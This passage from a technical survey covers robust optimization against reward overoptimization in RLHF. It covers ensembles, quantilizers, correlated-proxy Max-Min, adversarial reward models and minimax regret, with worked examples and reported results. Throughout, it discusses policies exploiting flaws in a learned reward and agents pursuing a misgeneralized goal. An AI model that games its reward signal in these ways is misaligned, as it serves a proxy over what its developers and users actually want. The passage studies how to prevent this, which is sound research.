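A developer can also estimate the reward model's error by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. Suppose three models score one response at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and all score another at 0.5. The first response ranks higher by the mean (0.6 against 0.5) but lower by the minimum (0.1 against 0.5). With the variance penalty, it ranks higher at $\lambda=0.5$ and lower at $\lambda=1$.

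Taking the minimum across reward models protects against overoptimization as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward. With a mean, by contrast, one faulty model can raise the result and the policy can exploit the fault. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) keeps only the minimum and the variance penalty, the two more effective options.

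Taking the minimum separately for each response enlarges the set of reward functions beyond the listed models. If one model scores two responses at 1 and 0 and another scores them at 0 and 1, both responses have a minimum of 0, as if the set included a third model that scored both at 0. MaxMin-RLHF instead takes the minimum of the policy's average rewards under each model, so the same reward function applies to the whole policy. An even mixture of the two responses then scores 0.5.

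The arbitrary level of each reward matters here too, because a reward model whose scores happen to be 2 points higher than the others' will probably never give the lowest score. The scores need a common zero, such as the reference policy's average on each prompt, before they are compared.

The larger weakness is that models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistakes. If every member overrates long answers, so does the minimum. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) notes a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when their members are pretrained separately, from different random seeds. Separate pretraining takes a lot of computation, so the paper instead uses members that share one encoder and differ only in a final linear layer. This saves most of the computation, but any error in the shared features is likely to affect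 every member.

An ellipsoidal uncertainty set is defined by a formula instead of a list of models. Assume that the reward is $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$ for known features $\phi$ and estimated weights $\hat\theta$, and let the matrix $\Sigma$ measure how much information the comparisons give about each direction in feature space. The penalty is then $\rho\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$, where $\rho$ sets the size of the ellipsoid and $v$ is the difference between the trained and reference policies' average features. Suppose the data determine the weight on clarity to within 0.1 and the weight on humour to within 1, with independent errors. With $\rho=1$, the penalty is 0.1 for a policy that raises average clarity by one unit and 1 for a policy that raises average humour by one unit. Training will therefore increase humour only if its estimated benefit is large.

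Huang and colleagues credit Zhu and colleagues (2023) with a pessimistic algorithm for the linear case whose guarantee, like χPO's, depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. They add that such results don't transfer directly to large language models. A language model's features change as it trains, so there is no fixed $\phi$ to define the ellipsoid.

### Hidden costs and the quantilizer

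The last row of the table assumes very little about what the reward model misses. Responses may do hidden harm of any kind, and the developer knows only that this harm averages at most $H$ when the reference policy answers. The developer could plausibly know this if the reference policy has been in use for some time without serious trouble.

The opponent's best plan is to put the whole cost on the response whose probability training has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is 50, the expected hidden cost can be $50H$, so the policy should limit the largest factor. With a limit of $1/q$, the policy gets the highest learned reward by raising the probability of the best responses by that factor and dropping the rest. This means sampling from the reference policy's top fraction $q$ of responses, ranked by learned reward. The resulting policy is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed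 in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizing a reward.

The best fraction balances the two terms:

$$\max_q\;\Big\{\text{average learned reward of the top fraction } q\;-\;\frac{H}{q}\Big\}.$$

If learned rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, the top fraction $q$ has an average reward of $1-q/2$, and the best choice is $q=\sqrt{2H}$. For $H=0.005$, the policy samples from the top 10%, has an average learned reward of 0.95 and has an expected hidden cost of at most 0.05. If the reference policy uses a harmful trick once in a thousand answers, this policy can use it at most once in a hundred.

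A developer can approximate a quantilizer without any training by drawing many responses from the reference policy and picking one at random from the top tenth. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of $n$ draws, has a similar limit. It makes no response more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so it multiplies any hidden harm by at most $n$. The drawback of a quantilizer is that it rarely gives responses that are very rare under the reference policy. If good answers to a prompt are one in a million, sampling from the top 10% will almost never find one.

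### True rewards that correlate with the proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* assumes instead that the proxy reward tracks the true one reasonably well on ordinary behaviour. It scales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The uncertainty set contains every reward whose correlation with the proxy under that policy is $c$.

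Each reward in the set has the form

$$R=c\,\hat r+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,N,$$

where $N$ is a component that the proxy misses entirely. $N$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and has no correlation with $\hat r$ under the reference policy. The policy's change in behaviour, $w-1$, splits in the same way into $m\hat r$, where $m=\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]$ is its gain on the proxy, and a remainder unrelated to the proxy. The average square of $w-1$ is $\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, here without the factor of one half, so the average square of the remainder is $\chi^2-m^2$. The opponent does most harm by making $N$ point directly against the remainder. The robust objective is therefore

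$$\max_\pi\;\Big\{c\,m-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-m^2}\Big\}.$$

Every reward in the set averages 0 under the reference policy, so a positive worst-case value guarantees an improvement over that policy, which the KL set could not do. The guarantee requires $m^2>(1-c^2)\chi^2$. The ratio $m/\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which is at most 1, measures how efficiently a policy turns departures from the reference into proxy reward. It must exceed 44% when the correlation $c$ is 0.9, and 92% when $c$ is 0.4.

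An earlier method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), subtracts a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward. It penalizes every departure from the reference policy, whereas the paper's worst-case objective, Max-Min, does not penalize the part of a departure that the proxy explains.

The limits on mean, variance and correlation don't restrict rewards for actions that the reference policy never takes, because all three are averages under that policy. The opponent can make the rewards for these actions arbitrarily low without leaving the set. In theory, this rules such actions out, because the chi-squared divergence becomes infinite. In practice, the algorithm estimates $w$ in large environments with a classifier trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and a poor classifier can miss new behaviour completely. The original ORPO code barely trained its classifier.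 In a traffic simulation, the classifier's loss stayed near 1.4, the value guessing would give, while longer training brought it below 0.2.

A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so the zero case doesn't strictly arise. But $w$ is a product of per-token ratios, so raising the probability of each of 200 tokens by 5% makes the response about 17,000 times as likely. A few such responses can dominate a sample estimate of $\chi^2$.

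### Results in five environments

The researchers tested Max-Min in five settings with a known flaw in the proxy:

- In Traffic, self-driving cars merge onto a highway. The true reward includes commute time, and the proxy uses speed instead.
- In Pandemic, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In Glucose, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient. The proxy measures the cost of treatment and the true reward measures health risk.
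- In Tomato, the policy waters plants on a grid, and the proxy pays a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In RLHF, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model answers prompts. A reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion supplies the true reward.

The training correlations were 0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 respectively. "ORPO, longer" is ORPO with the better-trained classifier. The rewards in the table are scaled so that the reference policy scores 0.

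| Environment | Method | True | Proxy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | ORPO | 16.9 | 3.4 | −19,600 |
| Traffic | ORPO, longer | 10.3 | 1.4 | −13,500 |
| Traffic | Max-Min | 12.7 | 3.6 | −268 |
| Pandemic | ORPO | −1.0 | 1.8 | −5,310,000 |
| Pandemic | ORPO, longer | 1.2 | 1.2 | −4,460,000 |
| Pandemic | Max-Min | 1.3 | 1.3 | −63 |
| Glucose | ORPO | 6,000 | 100 | −27.5 |
| Glucose | ORPO, longer | 6,300 | 116 | −8.8 |
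| Glucose | Max-Min | 6,300 | 103 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | ORPO | 6.3 | 6.8 | −1.5 |
| Tomato | ORPO, longer | 4.0 | 4.0 | −1.1 |
| Tomato | Max-Min | 4.6 | 4.7 | −1.4 |
| RLHF | ORPO | 8.3 | 0.63 | −1.84 |
| RLHF | Max-Min | 5.4 | 0.84 | −0.10 |

Max-Min has the best worst-case performance in every environment except Tomato, often by a huge factor. But it was trained on this measure, so the result mainly confirms that the optimizer worked. On the true reward, which no method was trained on, ORPO does better in Traffic, Tomato and RLHF. Pandemic is the only environment where reward hacking clearly occurred, in the sense that ORPO ended up below the reference policy. Max-Min avoided it there, as did ORPO with a better classifier.

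Every number in the last column is negative, while the reference policy scores 0 in the worst case. By the method's own criterion, the reference policy is therefore better than any of the trained policies, and none of them is guaranteed to improve on it. An exact solution to the robust problem couldn't score below 0, because the reference policy is one of the options, so the training runs stopped well short of the optimum.

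The worst-case column also leaves out actions the reference policy never took, and the paper reports their frequency separately. In Tomato, Max-Min takes them about a third as often as ORPO with the better classifier. Counting them would put Max-Min ahead only if each were worth less than about −13,500.

The RLHF test included an ensemble that averaged the rewards from five small reward models. On the original scale, the reference policy had a true reward of 15.97, the ensemble 16.12, Max-Min 16.32 and ORPO 16.51. The ensemble had the highest proxy reward of the four and the smallest gain in true reward. This fits the argument that taking the mean doesn't prevent overoptimization, but it doesn't test taking the minimum.

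### Adding knowledge of the features

The correlated set still contains many absurd rewards, such as one that penalizes a single harmless acceleration but not crashes. If the developer knows which features matter but not their weights, they can restrict the set to rewards of the form $\theta^\top\phi$ with non-negative weights and the same correlation. The linear version of Max-Min trains against this smaller set.

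The next table gives worst cases over linear rewards, first with the proxy's features, which the linear version used in training, and then with the true reward's features.

| Method | Traffic: proxy's features | Traffic: true features | Pandemic: proxy's features | Pandemic: true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Max-Min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear Max-Min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

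With the right features, the linear version is the only method whose worst case beats the reference policy. It also earns good true rewards, 16.5 in Traffic and 3.7 in Pandemic. When the features are wrong, its worst case falls below the reference policy in both environments. It also falls behind ordinary Max-Min in Traffic, where Max-Min's result hardly changes, but stays clearly ahead of Max-Min in Pandemic.

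The paper also presents the worst-case weights as a way to see which feature a policy exploits. These weights need careful reading, because in Traffic they fall mostly on acceleration during training, while the final evaluation puts very little weight there and much more on the distance between cars.

### Training the reward model against an adversary

A last approach tries to correct the learned reward before the policy exploits it. Adv-RM (Bukharin et al., 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write poor, unusual responses that still get a high score from the reward model. These responses then go into the reward model's training data. This improves the nominal model but leaves the uncertainty set unchanged. It doesn't guarantee protection against errors the adversary missed, and a policy trained later may search harder or in a different direction. Adv-RM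 combines easily with uncertainty sets, since the repaired reward model can serve as the centre of any of the sets above, and a more accurate centre justifies a smaller set.

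## Worst-case reward compared with worst-case regret

Two developers can agree on an uncertainty set and still train different policies, because the worst case depends on what they measure. Most of the methods so far look for the truth under which the policy earns the lowest reward or has the highest loss. Regret instead measures how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same truth. If $\mathcal R$ is the set of possible reward functions, the two objectives are

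$$\text{reward: }\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\mathbb E_\pi[r],\qquad\text{regret: }\min_\pi\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\max_{\pi'}\mathbb E_{\pi'}[r]-\mathbb E_\pi[r]\Big\}.$$

Decision theorists call the regret version minimax regret and usually trace it to a 1951 paper by Leonard Savage.

### A group that no policy can help

In the earlier example, group A valued the three responses at 1, 0 and 0.7, and group B valued them at 0, 1 and 0.6. The worst-group policy gave response 3 with probability 10/11 and response 2 otherwise. We now add a tiny group C that values every response at 0.1, perhaps because its members write in a language the model handles poorly.

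| Policy | A | B | C | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 3 (10/11) or 2 (1/11) | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.364 |
| Always response 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Response 1 (90%) or 2 (10%) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Response 2 (90%) or 1 (10%) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The worst-group value is 0.1 for every policy that gives A and B at least 0.1, so all of these policies score equally under the objective. Training would also stall, because an algorithm like MaxMin-RLHF, which updates on whichever group has the lowest reward, would pick C at every step, and no update can change C's reward.

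Group C has zero regret, because 0.1 is also the best it could get. The largest regret always belongs to A or B, so adding C doesn't change the minimax-regret policy. Allowing mixtures of the groups doesn't change it either. The best value in a mixed population is at most the weighted average of the groups' separate best values, so a mixture's regret never exceeds the largest group regret.

A developer could add a tie-break to worst-case reward that chooses, among policies with the same lowest value, the one with the highest next-lowest value. This restores the old policy here, but only while C is exactly indifferent between the responses. If C's value for response 1 were 0.11 instead of 0.1, the best worst-case policy would give response 1 about 89% of the time and response 2 otherwise. C's expected value would rise by 0.009, while B's would fall from 0.636 to 0.109.

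Regret also doesn't depend on where each reward's zero lies. Adding 1 to all of B's values, which earlier switched the worst-case-reward policy to response 1, leaves every regret unchanged. The rewards must still be on a common scale, because doubling B's values would double its regret and raise the probability of response 2 from 9% to 33%.

The same correction works for losses. In the earlier example, a model fits a group split 60/40 perfectly but has learned almost nothing about a group that agrees 95% of the time. Subtracting each group's best possible loss leaves an excess loss of 0.47 for the 95% group and none for the 60/40 group. In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) construct a case with two distributions and two candidate models in which minimizing the worst-case loss picks the model with a worst-case regret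 of 0.21 over the one with 0.03. They add that the minimax-regret model isn't better under every distribution in the set.

Computing regret requires estimating the best possible loss for each group. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) does this by training one extra model on each group's distribution. This takes a lot of compute when there are many groups, and the estimate will be poor for a group with little data.

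The choice of objective sometimes matters little. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) compares minimizing worst-case loss with minimizing worst-case regret over the same Wasserstein set. As the shift shrinks towards zero, minimizing worst-case loss achieves the best possible rate for regret, and so do many simpler methods. For larger shifts, minimizing worst-case loss can fall short of the best rate by a factor that depends on the number of dimensions. Minimizing worst-case regret still achieves that rate, as does an ordinary penalty on the size of the coefficient matrix.

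### Unsolvable mazes

Group C has a counterpart in reinforcement learning, where the uncertainty set can be a collection of training environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In one of its environments, a simulated mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is almost always in the top left corner, so going to the corner works nearly as well as going to the cheese.

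Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes have the cheese somewhere other than the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average may stop at this policy. Under minimax regret, the opponent can put all the weight on mazes with the cheese elsewhere, which exposes the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward under every distribution of mazes.

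This guarantee depends on the mouse seeing the maze. One policy can then be optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A language model that can't tell group A from group B has no such policy, and its worst-case regret can't go below 0.364.

With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents learned the wrong goal in two of three test environments unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished the two goals. In the third environment, 1% was enough. The most capable regret-based method edits high-regret levels to create similar ones. When given the true best reward for each level, it performed well at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

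When the best possible reward on a level is unknown, the method estimates it from the highest reward the agent has ever achieved there. The method did worse than ordinary training in an environment with keys and chests, where agents rarely reach a high reward by chance in the levels that matter. All the methods assume that the reward signal is correct in rare situations, which is often doubtful for a learned reward.

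The researchers also tried an opponent that looks for the lowest reward instead of the highest regret. In the cheese experiment, for most training mixtures, about 80% of the mazes it kept were unsolvable because walls separated the mouse from the cheese. The usual generators produced such mazes less than 20% of the time. Agents trained against this opponent failed even on ordinary mazes, because they rarely received any reward to learn from.

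Minimax regret can stall in a milder way. Suppose a group D asks questions that A and B never ask, so the policy could serve D perfectly at no loss to them. The largest regret cannot fall below 0.364 because A and B conflict, so the objective is the same whether D gets its best value or 0.3 less. Once training has minimized the largest regret, the objective does not reward improvements for other groups, a problem that *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls regret stagnation.

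### Regret over reward functions

For most problems, worst-case regret is much harder to compute than worst-case reward, because the comparison policy depends on which reward is true. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Wang, Liu and Blanchet, gives a case with an exact solution. Its uncertainty set contains every distribution over reward functions within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the learned reward. The developer fixes the policy before learning which reward is true, so only the average reward of each response matters. For each prompt, the set therefore reduces to the total-absolute-error set from the previous section, which contains all reward vectors whose total absolute difference from the learned rewards is at most $\delta$. If the developer can set the policy for each prompt independently, they can solve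 the problem one prompt at a time.

Let $\hat r_i$ be the learned reward of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ its probability. To make the policy look bad next to a rival that always gives response $i$, the opponent spends the whole budget on raising that response's reward. The rival gains $\delta$ and the policy gains only $\delta\pi_i$. The worst-case regret is therefore

$$\max_i\big\{\hat r_i+\delta(1-\pi_i)\big\}-\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r].$$

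The worst-case reward for the same set is $\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\delta\max_i\pi_i$. The opponent lowers the reward of the policy's most frequent response, regardless of how good it is. Under regret, the opponent instead raises the reward of a promising response that the policy gives too rarely.

Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the radius is 0.5.

| Policy | Probabilities | Learned reward | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
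|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Best worst-case reward | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Best worst-case regret | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The policy with the best worst-case reward has a higher worst-case regret than the policy from ordinary training. If the true reward for response 1 is 1.5, a policy that gives that response only half the time earns much less than one that always gives it.

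Wang, Liu and Blanchet call the general solution for regret a water-filling rule. Each response except the top one gets the probability

$$\pi_i=\frac{\max(\hat r_i-t,\,0)}{\delta},$$

and the top response gets the rest. The threshold $t$ falls as the radius grows, so more responses receive some probability. In the example, $t=0.65$, which gives response 2 a probability of $0.15/0.5=0.3$.

Both objectives start to use response 2 when the radius passes 0.2 and response 3 when it passes 1.8. At a radius of 0.25, however, worst-case reward already splits the probability evenly between the first two responses, while worst-case regret gives response 2 only 10%. At a radius of 3, worst-case reward gives each response a third, while worst-case regret gives them 47%, 40% and 13%, which still reflects the learned ranking.

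### From the formula to a GRPO bonus

A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so the training algorithm needs an approximation. Wang, Liu and Blanchet replace the maximum over responses with a smooth version, whose gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with an extra reward for each response:

$$\text{bonus}_i=\delta\,\frac{e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\hat r_j-\delta\pi_j)/\tau}}.$$

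Responses with a high learned reward and a low probability get the largest bonus. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the bonus is spread. The algorithm adds the bonus to the learned reward before GRPO compares the sampled responses to each prompt, and otherwise leaves GRPO unchanged.

Any complete response has a tiny probability, so the implementation uses each response's share of the total probability in its group of 16 samples. This works as intended if the sampled responses are about equally likely, but they usually aren't. Two responses of 100 tokens whose typical token probabilities differ by 10% differ in total probability by a factor of about 14,000. The sampling formula divides by each response's share, so one very unlikely response makes the denominator huge and shrinks every bonus in the group. Unless the code evens out the probabilities first, the smooth version would behave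 almost like plain GRPO.

A simpler "hard" version gives the whole bonus to the sampled response with the highest $\hat r-\delta\pi$. With the default radius, that bonus is 40 points, while learned rewards in the experiment rose by only two or three points on average over training. After GRPO rescales the group, the chosen response has a score of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26, so the update mostly reinforces the chosen response.

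### Results on a small model

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, with five random seeds. A reward model with 184 million parameters supplied the proxy reward, and a larger one supplied the gold reward used to judge the results. The two agreed on 85.7% of held-out pairs. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached, as an improvement over the initial model, and the proxy reward at the same point. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF.

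| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL from the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret, hard, fixed radius | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Worst-case regret, smooth, radius grows with drift | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

The best regret method beats GRPO by 0.16, but the hard version with a fixed radius does slightly worse than PPO and GRPO. Switching from reward to regret is therefore not enough to improve on ordinary training. The rest of the gain comes from the smooth bonus and the changing radius, though it's unclear how the smooth bonus works in practice.

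Preparing the experiment also relied heavily on the gold model. It labelled the 20,000 pairs used to fine-tune the proxy and helped set the initial radius and choose hyperparameters. The search for the winning version covered 20 combinations of settings, while the paper lists a single setting for most of the baselines. A developer with such a good judge could train on it directly. The gold model never supplied rewards during policy training, but reporting the peak gold score also assumes that someone knows when to stop training.

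Four other published remedies for overoptimization, including two kinds of reward ensemble, peaked between 0.87 and 1.00. All of them did worse than PPO and GRPO with no remedy, so they may not have suited this setup well. Every run also omitted the usual KL penalty, so the results don't show whether regret beats ordinary RLHF with a well-chosen penalty.

Nor does the poor result for worst-case reward count against that objective in general, since the total-absolute-error set is badly suited to text.

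Wang, Liu and Blanchet repeated the comparison with two other proxies. The methods' performance differed more clearly when the proxy agreed with the gold model on only 73.6% of pairs. At 95.2% agreement, they performed about equally well because the proxy had little error to guard against.

### When the learned ranking is wrong

The paper's main theoretical comparison assumes that the proxy ranks all responses correctly, even if its scores are wrong. Under that assumption, the regret policy gets at least as much true reward as the worst-case-reward policy with the same radius. The proof shows that the regret policy gives at least as much total probability to the top response, to the top two, to the top three and so on. Shifting probability toward higher-ranked responses cannot lower the true reward when the ranking is correct.

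But if the ranking is right, ordinary training does at least as well as either robust method, because it can always give the top-ranked response. The theorem does not cover the errors that cause overoptimization, where a bad response gets the highest score. The three policies from the worked example show what happens when the ranking is wrong. Each row gives the policies' average true reward for a different set of true rewards, all within the radius of 0.5.

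| True rewards | Ordinary | Worst-case regret | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0 (proxy is correct) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 1.5, 0.8, 0 (response 1 underrated) | 1.50 | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0 (response 1 overrated) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 1, 1.3, 0 (response 2 underrated) | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.15 |

The order of the three methods reverses if response 2 is truly better than response 1. The regret policy differs from the worst-case-reward policy only by moving 0.2 of the probability from response 2 to response 1, so it does better exactly when response 1 is truly better. In this example, worst-case regret is a compromise between trusting the proxy's ranking and ignoring it. The main proxy in the experiment ranked about one pair in seven differently from the gold model, and the rate is probably higher among the top-scoring responses that training favors.

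### When an absolute floor matters

Sometimes a developer cares more about guaranteeing a minimum reward than about missed opportunities. Suppose a standard answer to a question about medicine doses has a known value of 0.5, and an unfamiliar answer could be worth anything from 0 to 1. Maximizing worst-case reward means always choosing the standard answer, which guarantees a reward of 0.5. If a policy gives the unfamiliar answer with probability $q$, its regret is $0.5(1-q)$ when that answer is worth 1 and $0.5q$ when it is worth 0. Minimizing worst-case regret therefore means setting $q=0.5$, which guarantees a reward of only 0.25.

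If any value below 0.4 means that a patient could be harmed, the regret policy is unacceptable, because the chance that the unfamiliar answer is excellent does not justify that risk. Minimizing worst-case regret makes more sense when the worst outcome is a mediocre answer and the main risk is excessive caution.

A floor on worst-case reward is useful only if the reward's absolute level is meaningful, and preference comparisons don't determine that level. The developer would have to set it another way, for example by assigning a fixed reward to refusals or by asking people to rate responses as acceptable or harmful. The developer could also combine the two objectives by minimizing worst-case regret only among policies that meet the floor.

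### Ratios instead of differences

Distortion also compares a policy with the best alternative, but by dividing instead of subtracting. Brodkey and colleagues measured this ratio for each group. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study it for all users together in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They take the worst case over all populations of users whose values lie between 0 and 1 and who choose according to their own Bradley–Terry models.

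A group that gets 0.1 from everything has a ratio of 1, so it can't dominate this objective either. But which group is worst off can depend on whether we use the ratio or the regret. A group that gets 0.1 when it could have had 0.2 has a ratio of 2 and a regret of 0.1. A group that gets 0.6 when it could have had 1 has a ratio of 1.67 and a regret of 0.4. Doubling a group's values doubles its regret but leaves its ratio unchanged, while adding a constant to them changes its ratio but not its regret.

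Some distortion is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose people choose a response they value at 0 over one they value at 1 only 1% of the time. About 19% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits 50/50, so no amount of data reveals which response is special, even though its average value is 0.187 and the others' is 0.081. The ratio between these averages approaches 2.34 as the value the majority places on the other responses approaches 0.

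Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, never exceeds this limit when data are plentiful. RLHF and DPO can do much worse, particularly when a KL constraint keeps the policy close to the reference model. If most comparisons involve a popular response that the reference model almost never gives, the reward model fits those comparisons well but fits the few between other responses poorly, even though the policy can realistically choose only from those other responses. Gölz and colleagues show that the resulting distortion can grow exponentially with how reliably people choose the response they prefer.

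### Which policies count as comparators

Both regret and distortion depend on which policies could have been chosen. In the example with groups A and B, adding a fourth response worth 1.5 to B and −1 to A raises B's best possible value from 1 to 1.5, which increases B's regret under the original policy. The minimax-regret policy never gives the new response, but its probability of giving response 2 rises from 9% to 55%. A's value falls from 0.636 to 0.318, and B's rises to 0.818. Adding the response would not change the policy that maximizes worst-case reward.

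The developer may decide that a response so bad for A shouldn't count as a missed opportunity for B. That is a judgement about what B is entitled to, and it can't be settled mathematically. The same question arises for group C, which has no regret if the comparators are limited to policies the current model could learn from the current data, but may have the largest regret of any group if they include a model trained on more text in C's language.

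Tying the comparators too closely to the trained policy makes the measure meaningless. Gölz and colleagues consider comparing each policy only with policies no further from the reference model than it is. A method that never changed the reference model would then score perfectly, because its only comparator would be itself. They use a fixed KL limit instead.

A benchmark can also be too low because it ignores differences within a group. Brodkey and colleagues give an example in which half the users value only the first of two responses and half value only the second. The best fixed lottery gives them an average of 0.5, so a policy that achieves 0.5 has no shortfall against this benchmark. A policy that chose responses based on each user's type could give everyone 1.

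At the other extreme, a very broad list of comparators can pull the policy towards responses that are rare in the data. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove regret bounds for both objectives when larger reward errors are allowed for such responses. The bound for worst-case reward grows with how heavily the best policy relies on these responses, while the bound for worst-case regret grows with the difference between the best policy and any rival that could plausibly be optimal. If the best policy gives no response more than twice as often as it appears in the data, its factor in the first bound is at most 2. A plausible rival that always gives a response found in 1% of the data could raise the factor in the second bound to about 100. Their analysis compares only policies close to the initial model. This restriction excludes many such rivals, but also any large improvement that training might have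 found.

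## Setting the size of the set and sharing its budget

Every uncertainty set in the earlier sections has a number that fixes its size, such as a radius, a temperature or a correlation. Researchers have mostly picked this number by hand or by trying several values, as Xu and colleagues did with the temperature in KLDPO.

Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023) write in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* that if the radius is too small, the set may miss the true distribution, and the worst-case loss is then no longer an upper bound on the true loss. They add that if the radius is too large, the bound may be extremely loose and the decision overly conservative. In preference training, the effect of this conservatism depends on the type of set. A large label set returns the policy to the reference policy, while a large total-absolute-error set pushes it towards giving every response the same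 probability, which would make a language model produce gibberish.

### Sampling error and lasting change

A radius can guard against both sampling error and real change in users, but only sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose 60% of a population prefers the first of two responses. With $n$ independent labels, the observed share is within about $0.96/\sqrt n$ of the true share 95% of the time. That is 9.6 percentage points for 100 labels and about 1 point for 10,000.

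Suppose that preferences will shift by 5 points after the model is in use. More labels from the old population make the estimate of the old share more precise but don't help predict the shift. A radius that covers both errors is 14.6 points at 100 labels, 6.0 at 10,000 and 5.1 at a million. If a developer shrank the whole radius in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, it would be about 0.1 points at a million labels, and the new population would be far outside the set. To estimate the part of the radius that covers the shift, the developer needs data from more than one population or period, and has to assume that the next shift will be about as large as past ones.

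More data also doesn't remove a systematic error in the nominal model, so the radius can't safely shrink below a certain minimum. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) call this minimum a robustness floor in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If a reward model overrates every long answer by 0.3, the radius has to stay at 0.3 or more, and a set of that size usually allows the same error on short answers, where the model may be accurate. Their method uses held-out outcomes to move the centre of the set and change its shape, so that a smaller set can contain the truth. They tested it on synthetic forecasts and power outages. For text, a developer would need trustworthy ratings of responses as the held-out outcomes.

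### Radii that contain the truth with a stated probability

Statistical theory can supply the radius for sampling error. Kuhn and colleagues show that if the set contains the true distribution with probability $1-\eta$, then with at least that probability the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true loss for every policy at once, including the trained one. This result assumes that the data are independent draws from the population the developer cares about.

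With a Wasserstein distance in $d > 2$ dimensions, the required radius shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. Halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as much data, or 1,024 times in ten dimensions. Text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Kuhn and colleagues note that linear prediction models avoid this problem because their loss depends on the data only through a one-dimensional projection.

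A divergence set centred on the data can't contain a distribution that includes a new prompt, but the guarantee does work for a fixed list of user groups. Sahu and Wells (2025), in *DRO-REBEL*, use a standard chi-squared test to set the radius for $K$ groups:

$$\varepsilon_n=\frac{\chi^2_{K-1,\,\alpha}}{n},$$

where the numerator is the value that a chi-squared variable with $K-1$ degrees of freedom stays below with probability $\alpha$. Their divergence omits the factor of one half. With 15 equal groups and 16,000 pairs, the 95% radius is about 0.0015, which lets one group's share rise from 6.7% to 7.6%. If the group doubled its share, covering the change would take a radius of 0.071, some 48 times as large. A radius that is right for sampling error can thus give almost no protection against real change.

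In less simple cases, the developer rarely knows the constants in the formula. *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* (2020) adds that radii from theory are typically too conservative even when the constants are known. One reason is that a good decision doesn't require the set to contain the true distribution. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) describes an alternative, the Wasserstein profile function. With this approach, the set only has to contain some distribution under which the truly best parameters would be optimal.

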